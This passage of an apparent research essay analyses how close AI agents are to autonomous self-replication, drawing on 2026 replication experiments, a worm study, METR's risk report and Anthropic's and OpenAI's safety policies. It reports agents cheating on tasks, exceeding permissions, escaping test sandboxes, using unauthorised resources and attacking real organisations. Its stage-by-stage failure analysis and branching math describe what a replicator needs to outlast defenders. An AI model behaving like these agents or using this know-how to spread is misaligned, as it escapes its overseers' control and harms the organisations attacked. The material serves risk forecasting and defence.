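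When the second agent started but the run still failed, the usual causes were a full context window or a file transfer that timed out. Palisade attributes the failures to these causes "rather than capability limits". That distinction matters little for an agent that has to run unattended. An agent that can't transfer a large file over a slow connection, or keep its own record short enough to finish the job, isn't reliable enough to replicate, however much it knows about computers. The distinction matters more for predicting progress, because a better harness could fix both problems without a new model.

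Many runs also ended in refusal. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 runs against the first target, more than it lost at all other stages combined, and GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82. Counting refusals as failures lowers Qwen3.5-122B's success rate from 19% to 7% and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%. Palisade found the refusals inconsistent. They are weak evidence of what the models could do, but they matter a lot for estimating how often an ordinary user's agent would go along with such a task.

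### Copies of copies

Self-replication can continue only if the copies can also copy themselves. To test whether they could, Palisade saved machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had set up a copy and let the copy attack a second target. Copies made in that round then attacked a third target.

| | First target | Second target | Third target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took control | 64% | 94% | 96% |
| Working copy | 19% | 9% | 6% |
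| Working copy, given control | 30% | 9% | 7% |

Palisade concludes that the copies mostly kept the ability to attack new targets and make further copies. This is clearly true of break-ins, which improved, but an agent that had gained control of a target was three to four times less likely to complete the replication in the later rounds. One possible reason is that the later copies worked from machines that another agent had set up, each with its own arrangement of files and start-up programs. The targets also differed between rounds, so the experiment can't show which factor caused the drop. If untidy set-ups caused it, errors could build up over generations even when every copy of the weights is perfect.

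Each of these rounds began from a saved success. At these rates, an unbroken chain would succeed about once in a thousand tries. Palisade demonstrated an unbroken chain with the more reliable Qwen3.6-27B, which started on a rented machine in Canada and made three copies in succession, in the US, Finland and India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the start. The researchers stopped the chain after the third copy, which was still working. This single chain shows that the sequence is possible, but not how often it would fail.

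The more serious limitation is that the targets were easy to break into. Each had a single, easily exploited weakness and nothing to detect or slow an intruder, and the agent knew where to find its target. A real replicator would have to search the internet for machines that were reachable, badly protected and powerful enough to run the model. Palisade thinks this search is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but did not test it. Expert hacking may therefore still be an obstacle, despite the near-perfect break-in rate. The experiment paired an easy version of the break-in with a fairly realistic version of the routine stage, so it is unsurprising that capable models had more trouble with the latter.

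### A worm that failed more often at breaking in

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reported the opposite pattern. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The worm in this study used an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI models. The researchers released it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices, with weaknesses that are common in real company networks. Each time, it ran for seven days without human help.

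On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Break-in failed on about ten machines, and copying failed on fewer than three. In the formula's terms, P(control) was 70% and P(copy, given control) was 88%, which gives 62% overall.

Guan and colleagues report that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but this figure seems to be a share of the weaknesses the worm found. It matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses identified, whereas 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Their 61.8% for copying is a share of all the machines.

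The worm's success rate was lower per attempt than per machine because it could retry machines where it had failed. It correctly identified a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in about 53% of those cases, and then copied itself about 88% of the time, which gives an overall success rate of about 37% per attempt. If every attempt were independent, two attempts per machine would reach 60% of the network and three would reach 75%. The worm presumably had time for more than two in a week, yet it reached only 62%. It probably could not access some machines, or failed on them however often it tried.

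Copying was easier in this test for two reasons. The researchers gave the worm ready-made copying tools, so the agent had less to work out. Many devices also had too little computing power to run the model, so the worm installed only the agent software on them. That software sent its requests to a copy of the model on a more powerful infected machine. On these devices, the worm didn't have to transfer and start a huge model file, the steps at which most Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 runs failed.

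The two studies don't contradict each other, because neither had both stages at realistic difficulty. Palisade simplified the break-in and found that copying was the problem, whereas Guan and colleagues found that the break-in was the problem after they simplified copying.

A lack of hacking expertise may not explain every failed break-in, either. Guan and colleagues list the usual weaknesses of models this small: they repeat attacks that have already failed, lose passwords from memory before they need them, confuse their connections to different machines, write programs with syntax errors and lack specialist knowledge. Only the last of these concerns hacking expertise, and the others would also disrupt a week of office work.

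The researchers suspect that small models already make good enough decisions and mainly lack information. Their harness supplied relevant technical facts and kept a record of what the agent discovered. With this help, the worm exploited three weaknesses that became public after the model's training ended. If the researchers are right, a good harness can make up for missing expertise as well as poor memory. But they did not compare the effects of the technical facts and the record in the part of the work that produced the headline figures, so it is unclear which mattered more.

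Nobody was defending this network, and the researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide. The worm spread for a week under those conditions, which is weak evidence about how long it would survive on a network where someone was looking for it.

### Small models and cheap devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), released by Anthropic on 12 October 2026, is the most recent large test. It examined whether models could spread across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models must be small to run on these devices, and small models are usually less reliable.

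The first test covered only the set-up stage. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to get another small model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, points out that software without any intelligence usually gets stuck at this stage. Every device has its own drivers, memory limits and incompatible program versions, and a fixed list of commands can't anticipate them all.

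To test the full sequence, the researchers connected eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and put an agent on one. The agent had to find the others, get onto them, install a working model and start the next round. Among the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

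A model can do well at each step of a long task and still fail the task, because every step is another chance to fail. If the eight machines include the starting one, GLM-5.2 made 34 of 35 possible copies, or 97%. An agent with that success rate would make seven copies in a row about 82% of the time, close to the four in five that the researchers saw. With a success rate of 84% per copy, it would make all seven about 30% of the time, and with 45%, about 0.4% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because a real agent may get several tries at each machine, but they show that a moderate improvement at one stage can turn near-certain failure into frequent success.

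In another of Zhou and Freeman's experiments, when an agent failed or got stuck at the set-up stage, a new agent took over with the previous one's notes on the errors it had met and the fixes it had tried. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time. According to 华尔街见闻, later generations succeeded between 61% and 84% of the time, with no change to the model's weights.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a harness can supply error recovery that a model lacks. In the business experiments, by contrast, agents wrote bad policies into their notes and then followed them. The difference may be how soon a mistake becomes visible. A false note about how to install a model soon leads to a visible failure, because the installed model either responds or doesn't, while one about how to treat suppliers can cost money for months before anyone connects it with the losses.

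Advice from a stronger model, however, didn't help. The researchers let Qwen3.5-9B consult Claude Opus 4.8 when it got stuck, but the small model was too confused to ask useful questions. An adviser can help fix an error only if the agent notices what has gone wrong and can describe it. The notes avoided this problem because the next agent received them without having to ask.

In a separate test of the hardware, the researchers bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter model among them, because no single box had enough memory. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, so writing a 300-token action takes 13 minutes. The freelance agent in the earlier budget example took 500 actions a day, which would take more than four days at this speed, even if reading took no time. The researchers did the installation themselves, so the experiment shows only that the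 hardware is adequate.

*Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an estimate that each copy would probably take a day or more. This makes reliability more important, because a household device may restart, lose its connection or be unplugged in that time, and an agent that needs thirteen minutes to think about each step is slow to notice. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026.

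### How much the objections undercut

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system project Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusions. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), he argued that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo made similar objections.

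Kurtzer is right about self-replication in the narrow sense. GLM-5.2 was too large for the imitated devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. It installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each machine. Switching off the server would have stopped the spread. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any model can copy itself across household devices. That would require a model small enough to fit on the devices and reliable enough to direct the copying, and no model tested met both requirements. Palisade's Qwen models did copy themselves, but onto machines with much more powerful hardware.

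The objection about hacking is also correct, and The Dispute Index notes that Zhou and Freeman concede it. The devices required no login, so the measured success is an upper limit on what to expect from real ones. But this doesn't affect the result for the small models, which failed to complete the sequence even without having to break in. Their failure is more informative because the test was unrealistically easy. With the break-in removed, it is also clearer that the remaining, mostly routine stages were enough to stop these models.

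Kurtzer means by "no agency" partly that the researchers' own software launched the agents and partly that the instructions told them to spread. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes his conclusion that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". This objection matters to the worry that a model might start replicating on its own initiative, because the experiment offers no evidence about that. It has little force against the possibility that a person launches a replicator on purpose, since that person would also write the instructions and start the program.

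His criticism applies in part to the other studies. In the tests by Palisade and by Guan and colleagues, people also set the goal and chose machines with known weaknesses. In all three 2026 tests, the agents took machines over instead of renting them, so they needed no customers, bank account or proof of identity. They also did not have to keep a copy running for months. RepliBench is the only test that includes both obtaining resources and staying in place, and it tests them separately. The 2026 results therefore apply to the first hours or days of a replicator that steals its computing power.

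### The stage of greatest loss in each study

The table uses pass rates among the runs that reached a stage wherever the studies allow it.

| Study | What the researchers supplied or made easy | Where agents failed most |
|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | Accounts for most tasks | Nearly everywhere beyond the easiest tasks |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Access to the place for the copy | Copying, the only stage tested: 21 of 32 systems failed |
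| RepliBench, 2025 | A separate starting point for each task | Setting up copies, keeping access and passing identity checks |
| Palisade, Claude and GPT models, 2026 | A known target with one easy weakness | Copying: 215 of 228 failed runs |
| Palisade, Qwen models, 2026 | The same | Copying for three models; the fourth failed about equally at both stages |
| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | Ready-made copying tools and an undefended network | Break-in: 30% of machines, against 12% of the rest at copying |
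| Zhou and Freeman, small models, 2026 | Devices that required no login | Completing the steps in sequence |
| Zhou and Freeman, GLM-5.2, 2026 | The same, and a separate server for the directing model | One machine missed in five trials |

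## Could the threat arrive without this reliability, or wait on something else?

A population of replicators can grow even if most of its attempts at copying fail. What counts is how many working copies each one makes, on average, before it breaks or somebody shuts it down. Mathematicians call this kind of growth a branching process. If each copy makes k attempts and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average is

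m = k × p.

If m is 1 or less, the population will eventually die out. If m is above 1, it can grow indefinitely, although bad luck may still wipe it out while it is small.

In Palisade's experiment, Claude Opus 4 produced a working copy in only 6% of its runs. An agent that bad would be useless for most jobs. But if it could make 20 attempts, it would leave 1.2 working copies on average, and its descendants could multiply. The chance q that a single founder's line dies out satisfies

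q = (1 − p + p × q)^k,

because the line ends only if every attempt either fails or produces a copy whose own line ends. With 20 attempts at 6% each, q is about 0.67, so the line still dies out about two times in three. In 29% of cases, the founder leaves no copies at all.

| Attempts per copy, at 6% each | Average working copies | Chance that one founder's line dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 100% |
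| 20 | 1.2 | 67% |
| 30 | 1.8 | 25% |
| 50 | 3.0 | 5% |

If somebody launched ten founders with 20 attempts each, all ten lines would die out only about 2% of the time. On these assumptions, launching many founders can make up for unreliable copying.

### When numbers are not enough

Each copy has to last long enough to make its 20 attempts. At one attempt a day, it must keep its machine paid for and running for nearly three weeks, which itself takes some reliability. If every copy faces the same daily risk of shutdown, some will get one attempt and others a hundred. In that case, a line in which each copy produces 1.2 working copies on average dies out with probability 1/1.2, or about 83%.

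Failures can be expensive too. In the earlier budget, the freelance agent with the median-priced model needed about two months to save enough to run a new copy for a month. If only 6% of new copies worked and each failure used up the whole sum, the agent would need 33 months of savings for every working copy. If each failure cost only $10, the failures would cost about $160 per working copy, or half a month's surplus.

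A reply to *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that agents can limit the loss from each failure by giving each copy few resources. It predicts that replicators will be "r-selected", a biological term for species, such as dandelions, that have many offspring and invest little in each. An agent with enough cryptocurrency to buy 500 million tokens of model use could give it all to one copy, or give 100 copies enough for 5 million tokens each. The second plan looks safer because agents are bad at holding on to money, and if a thief empties one wallet, 99 copies remain.

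Dividing the money protects against theft but makes it harder for a copy to earn its first income. The freelance agent used about 10 million tokens a day. At that rate, a copy with 5 million tokens would have half a day to find a customer, do the work and get paid, while a copy with the full 500 million would have seven weeks.

The reply also adds the condition that whatever empties one wallet must not work on the others. Copies that inherit the same notes may not meet it. For example, a version of the agent might have a 50% chance of carrying a flaw in its notes that ruins every attempt at copying, and otherwise succeed 12% of the time. The average is still 6%. But if all ten founders are that version, they die out at least half the time, compared with 2% when their failures were independent, and launching a hundred founders wouldn't bring that below half.

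Failed attempts may also attract attention. If a copy keeps trying until defenders trace one of its failures and remove it, and they trace a share a of failures, it makes

m = p / ((1 − p) × a)

working copies on average. An agent that succeeds 6% of the time breaks even only if defenders trace no more than about one failure in 16. An agent that succeeds 81% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's test, would average more than four working copies even if its first failure always got it removed. A reliable replicator can therefore survive much more alert defenders.

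AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows that one agent's behaviour can get the others stopped too. In July 2026, unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test set off an alarm. Within an hour, AISI had stopped every run of the test, though most of the agents had behaved as intended. AISI owned the machines, so it could act faster than anyone could against copies spread across many hosts.

Agents can do better than independent trial and error if they share what they learn. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe about 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages during a test and together reached milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The group could afford many failures because OpenAI was paying for the computing. Many of the agents also shared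 a mistaken belief and spent days trying to get past a check that, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, the test's scoring program never made.

### Can evolution rescue a bad replicator?

*Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that an agent that replicates poorly at first might get better at it. Copies can differ in their notes and instructions, and the copies that spread best will become more common. Agents might also improve their copies deliberately, which living things can't do.

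A shrinking population gets few chances to improve in this way. If each agent makes m working copies on average, and m is below 1, a founder leaves an average of m/(1 − m) descendants in total. That is four at m = 0.8 and 49 at m = 0.98. One of those copies would have to improve enough to raise m above 1. Evolution can help replicators that already almost succeed, or populations that people keep restarting, but it is unlikely to rescue a single agent that usually fails. The post makes a similar point in the discussion, that plenty of evolutionary lineages go extinct.

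A population can also persist without being very dangerous. The commenter who expects many cheap copies thinks the first replicators will mostly run scams and be bad at them. They might still do real harm in large numbers, but a population that survives because one attempt in 17 works can't be counted on to carry out a long plan. Having many copies greatly lowers the reliability needed for spreading, but lowers it much less for a complicated crime in which every stage has to succeed.

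### Help from tools and people

An agent can also hand the chores it does badly to tested programs, which do a step the same way every time. The worm that Guan and colleagues studied copied itself with ready-made tools. Such tools are less useful when the situation changes, such as when a hosting company redesigns its sign-up page or a customer disputes a bill.

People can deal with surprises like these. In 2023, GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, though researchers had supplied the account and the money. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that people may help replicators at any stage because an agent persuades or pays them, or appeals to their ideology. It mentions a developer who wants to create and release self-replicating agents.

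Hiring a person for one hour a week at $20 an hour costs about $87 a month, roughly a quarter of the $335 surplus in the earlier budget. A human partner helps most by fixing errors that a lone agent couldn't undo. If a host closes an account by mistake, a customer with a legal identity can phone and sort it out. In the earlier upkeep example, where one failed job in ten was fatal, an agent had a 15% chance of surviving a year. A partner who rescued it from nine in ten of those fatal failures would raise that chance to 83%.

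A willing criminal would be more useful still, because an agent that hires strangers has to find them, explain the work, check it and pay on time. Luna had willing staff and still failed for months to deal with one employee's lateness.

Human help is an exception to the claim that every route requires a reliable agent, but it is hard to scale. If each copy needs an hour of help a week, 1,000 copies need 25 people working full time, and any of them may quit, steal the money or talk to the police. Agents that rely on people also fall outside the 2023 definition of autonomous replication, which excludes human help, though that distinction may make little difference to the victims.

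In a 2024 forum debate, one participant predicted that this dependent kind of replication would come first. If an agent earns more than it costs, its owner can keep the profit, and so has a reason to rent more computers and let the agent adapt to whatever makes the most money. An owner tired of setting up each new server might hand over that job too. The agent would then take over chores one at a time while a person is still there to correct it, so it wouldn't need to be reliable at all of them at the start.

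### Renting the model

A replicator that rents its model avoids the steps that stopped most of the Claude and GPT runs in Palisade's test. *Personality Self-Replicators* states that current models can easily copy the replicator's text files and install a harness, and credits RepliBench with describing this route first.

Some hosts offer basic servers free, but that saves little because, in the earlier budget, the server cost $20 a month and the median-priced model cost $645. The agent has to find that money every month unless it is using somebody else's account. The post lists ways agents have tried to earn it, including prediction markets, odd jobs and issuing cryptocurrency. Many attempts failed and some succeeded, although according to the post, results are hard to separate from hype when people are selling guides to getting rich with OpenClaw.

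A reader who was running an OpenClaw agent for research gave two practical reasons for doubt. First, a useful agent needed one of the best models with a large context window, which was expensive. Second, his own agent could work in the background but often stopped to ask permission, even for things he wanted it to do.

Renting a model gives the agent less technical work but makes everyday reliability more important. The agent must earn money, pay two companies and keep its notes in order for as long as it exists. A replicator that rents its model may well arrive earlier than one that runs its own weights, as the post predicts. If it does, it will probably be because someone else was paying or because agents had become good enough at these chores.

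This route also makes all the copies depend on the same few companies. According to the post, open-weight models were still poor at long tasks in early 2026, so the companies with the best models could stop most such agents by refusing to serve them. A provider that refuses can cut off all the copies using its model at once. That protection weakens as open-weight models improve, because an agent can switch to a model that no single company controls.

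### Agents that get stuck on strategy

Agents may become reliable enough and still lack something else. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used and supervised AI agents. METR considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one.

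A rogue deployment inside an AI company comes close to testing whether everyday reliability is the last capability to arrive, because the company has already done most of the routine work. If that work were the only obstacle, agents there should have been able to keep a rogue deployment going.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by a nonprofit that gives career advice, explains that agents could get roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for and set up machines to run more agents. But to last for weeks while a company was looking for them, they would have to make many correct decisions in a row without a catastrophic mistake. They would have to keep their passwords working, prepare backups and leave records that stood up to an investigation.

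Part of this is ordinary reliability, since one expired password can end the operation. But agents also made plans that were bad from the start. An agent that knows what to do but sometimes makes mistakes will succeed on some attempts, while one that chooses a bad plan will probably fail the same way each time it tries.

80,000 Hours describes an experiment that gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. It made $0 in each of four runs. If it had a 50% chance of earning something in each run, the chance of four failures in a row would be only 6%. This suggests a lasting weakness, though not necessarily one of strategy, since four days is a short time to find customers and many people would also have earned nothing.

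METR connects this weakness to feedback. Where trial and error is slow or risky, agents make serious errors of judgment that a competent person would probably avoid. An agent can't learn to survive an investigation through repeated failure, as it can when writing a program, because the first failure ends the deployment.

Lack of feedback also explains some of the mundane failures. The agents in *Vending-Bench* did not notice for weeks that they had misunderstood a delivery date, and Luna's shop could lose money for a long time before the agent learned which decision was to blame. According to 80,000 Hours, Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale. Ordering supplies is a chore, but knowing how many a small shop needs takes judgment, so the two skills are harder to separate in practice than in a list of tasks.

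The report's main weakness as evidence here is its age. METR assessed models in use in February and March 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues reported rapid progress in November. The report may also be incomplete. Companies could withdraw without the public finding out, and they could remove confidential information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions.

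For a rogue deployment in spring 2026, strategic judgment probably fell further short of what was needed than everyday reliability did. This is less clear for a replicator in the outside economy, where agents still had trouble earning enough to cover their costs and fewer people might be looking for them than inside a company that suspected an intruder.

### Would an agent want to?

An agent with every skill needed to replicate might never do so because nothing leads it to try. In its progress report, METR said it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. But it found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

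Such behaviour can include getting extra resources. 80,000 Hours describes a run in which Opus 4.6 was supposed to use an older model, but the account for it had run out of credit. Opus searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. An agent might likewise start a small rogue deployment to get computing power it needs for its job. It would normally have no reason to continue once the job was done, whereas a replicator has to keep going for months.

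OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed incidents in mid-2026 in which agents under test took unauthorised actions against real organisations to complete their tasks. Constantin (2026), in *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware*, counted at least four such disclosures in a month. Only some of the incidents were escapes, though news reports often used that word for them.

OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. AISI's testers, by contrast, had deliberately allowed internet access. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent was active over several days and changed its approach when people objected. Its most serious attempts failed because people were suspicious and refused to cooperate.

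Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents that could reach the internet because of a set-up error, although their instructions said they couldn't. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. It saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and none copied itself out. The rate of about one in 23,500 isn't comparable with AISI's one in 12, because AISI's agents had open internet access and some had faulty instructions that made their task seem impossible by the intended route.

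One of the Anthropic runs included the kind of chore that stopped agents in 2025. Claude needed an account on a public website and found that it first needed several other things, one of which cost money. It tried several ways to raise the money and failed, then went back a few steps and got the account another way. The agent showed considerable persistence and error recovery, but it still couldn't earn a small sum when it needed one.

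These agents kept going for hours or days in real systems, which most earlier tests could not show. But somebody else paid for their computers and models and set their goal, so their persistence is little evidence of whether an agent would decide to operate independently, or how it would manage once the payments stopped.

Lack of motive is therefore a good reason to expect few replicators to start by themselves. It offers much less protection against a person who wants one, because that person can write the goal into the instructions. Motive also doesn't fit the definition of a gating skill. A developer could change a model's inclinations in the next training run without changing its abilities. If some copies are more inclined to spread than others, those copies will make up a growing share of the population.

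### Can it afford the hardware?

A replicator that carries its own weights needs somewhere to run them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs 13 of them just to hold its weights. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, they cost about $18,700 a month. The freelance agent that earned $1,000 a month could not pay that alone. Nineteen such agents sharing the chips could cover the rent, with almost nothing left over.

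Hardware costs thus set a minimum size for this kind of population. A line that starts from one founder and grows slowly may run out of money long before it has 19 members with an income. An operator could reduce the requirement to four chips and about $5,800 a month by storing each of the model's numbers in a quarter of the space, though this usually reduces accuracy. A model with ten trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need 125 chips and about $180,000 a month.

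Hardware and reliability are hard to separate as limits because larger models are usually more reliable but cost more to run. This trade-off kept the agents in Zhou and Freeman's test from running on household devices alone. Better small models or cheaper hardware would each be enough to remove that obstacle. Neither helps an agent that rents its model and pays for hardware only indirectly, through the model company's prices.

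### How good are the defenders?

The branching-process condition also shows how much defenders have to do. They can end a population's growth without finding every copy. They only have to bring the average number of working copies below 1, which means stopping more than a share

1 − 1/m

of copies before they reproduce. Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how many people need to be immune to stop a disease. For the agent with 20 attempts at 6%, the share is 17%. For an agent with 20 attempts at 81%, it is 94%. Defenders can suppress a clumsy replicator with a modest effort, but a reliable one would require them to catch nearly everything.

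They also have to notice it. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an agent on a rented server looks like any other web application that uses a language model, unless it does obvious harm. The evidence from the 2026 incidents is mixed. Hugging Face found and stopped the intruders itself. But when Anthropic tried to contact three organisations affected by its incidents, the two it reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic itself discovered those incidents in late July, although the earliest dated from April.

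Even a successful takedown may not last. The post cites Emotet, a malicious program that police from eight countries disrupted in 2021 by seizing servers and arresting people. It was spreading again within a year. Emotet had human operators who could rebuild it, so it is more like a replicator with a criminal partner than one that operates alone.

One commenter on the post thinks that half-hearted countermeasures could make matters worse, as when a patient stops taking antibiotics too early. The surviving copies would be those the measures don't affect, and they would have less competition. This is a reasonable worry if copies differ in ways that matter and defenders stop while some are left. But if defenders keep the average number of new copies each copy makes below 1 for the surviving kinds too, the population still dies out, so sustaining the countermeasures matters more than waiting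 for a perfect method.

Defenders can postpone the threat by raising the reliability an agent needs to replicate and acquire resources.

### Whether it would matter

The 2024 debate was mostly about whether autonomous replication deserved so much attention. One side considered it a neglected danger. Critics replied that escaped AI agents would be at a permanent disadvantage. They would have to cover their own costs and resist attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models, with far less computing power.

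The critics also thought that the AI systems companies run deliberately were more worrying. While a few rogue agents struggled to survive, companies would be running millions of copies of models that might have the same faults, and some of those copies would be doing sensitive work such as AI research. They would already have good hardware and people's trust, and could do damage without replicating on their own.

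Defenders of the idea answered that rogue agents could matter even if they never caught up. If people decided to slow AI development because it had become dangerous, they could find and restrain companies, which have employees and offices, but a population of agents that kept improving itself would be harder to restrain. Another participant pointed out that an agent whose only goal was to copy itself would need only to cover its costs, without competing with anybody.

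The two sides set different standards for the threat. One requires an agent only to cover its costs, for which it needs customers, a working server and a tolerable error rate. The other requires it to keep up with the leading AI companies, so it also has to do original research on a small fraction of their hardware. An agent could pay its bills without a mistake for years and still be unable to do that research.

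## What have evaluators and safety policies used as the warning sign?

A company that promises stronger safeguards once its models can do X is predicting that X will come before the danger, but not too long before. If X comes too early, the company pays for safeguards that nobody needs yet and will be tempted to drop the promise. If X comes too late, the safeguards won't be in place when the danger arrives. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR have chosen different warning signs for autonomous replication since 2023, and most of them have been dropped or can no longer be measured.

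### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic (2023) made replication a trigger for stricter safeguards in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to match its safeguards to its models' abilities. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the safety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed "autonomous replication in the lab". Anthropic would then have to protect the weights well enough that attackers without government backing were unlikely to steal them, and have experts try to misuse the model before its release.

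The replication test consisted of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, with five placeholder examples. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and crossed the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computing per try, roughly the cost of an expert for eight hours. If a task needed a hosting account, the testers supplied one with money in it, because they weren't testing whether a model could get past websites' defences against bots.

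This test required very little reliability. If tries are independent, a model with a 10% chance of success per try at each of the five tasks would cross the threshold about 77% of the time, but would complete all five in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. Anthropic set the bar low on purpose because it wanted a warning well before the danger and expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeded one time in ten. It initially guessed that the ability to replicate and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world would belong at ASL-4.

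In October 2024, version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of advanced software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation but not trigger ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had adopted the original threshold to have one in place while it worked out what the threats were, and it now believed that replication abilities at that level did not require ASL-3. The policy also added a threshold for AI research, which a model could reach by doing all the work of an entry-level researcher.

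Anthropic had chosen the 2023 tasks as simpler steps towards replication. The new checkpoint's tasks were just as long, but they measured general software ability, which Anthropic considered a step towards both replication and automated research.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) treated failure at the checkpoint as enough to rule out the research thresholds. Once models passed, Anthropic would have to test for those thresholds directly, and by February 2026 it was doing so. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but found that possibility increasingly difficult to rule out and the assessment more subjective than it would like. METR put the same model's time horizon at about 12 hours, beyond the checkpoint's range.

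Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, mentions replication only in its changelog, which gives no separate reason for dropping the checkpoint. The remaining thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The last mainly covers models that could sabotage an organisation that relies on them, so it fits a rogue deployment better than an agent supporting itself outside it.

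Anthropic's general explanation is that it can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It must now argue its case in a risk report that it publishes every three to six months. It can discuss replication there, but the policy doesn't require it to.

### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) put replication under "model autonomy" and defined four risk levels. The right-hand column shows what OpenAI would allow at each level if its safeguards didn't bring the risk down to a lower one.

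| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when told to | Release it |
| Medium | Robustly complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server or doing a freelance job; or complete well-specified coding tasks on a simple project | Release it |
| High | Do new, open-ended machine-learning work in a company's real code | Develop it further, but not release it |
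| Critical | Survive profitably and replicate with minimal instruction; or escape with its own weights; or do AI research autonomously | Neither release it nor develop it further |

The Medium level came close to using everyday reliability as a warning sign, since it required a model to complete chains of errands robustly. But a model could reach the same level through simple coding alone. The scale also placed errands below machine-learning work, which suggests that models were expected to master errands first. Agents have developed in nearly the opposite order, solving hard coding problems while still making bad mistakes running a shop.

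OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) split model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, which can hold up a release. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories, which OpenAI studies but which can't hold up a release by themselves.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that the threat models for autonomy and replication were not yet mature enough, but did not say which criteria they failed. Severity may be one difficulty, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A slowly growing population of agents running clumsy scams would fall well short of that, and defenders might still be able to remove it.

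OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication also excludes any route that uses an ability from a tracked category, so an agent that replicates by breaking into computers counts under cybersecurity. That leaves only replication through accounts, customers and rent. OpenAI's policy can therefore delay a release because a model could replicate by hacking, but not because it could replicate by this more ordinary route.

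Some replicators may fit neither the cybersecurity category nor the replication category. Cybersecurity safeguards become mandatory when a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. An agent that spread only by hacking badly protected machines might not meet that threshold, but the hacking would exclude it from the replication category.

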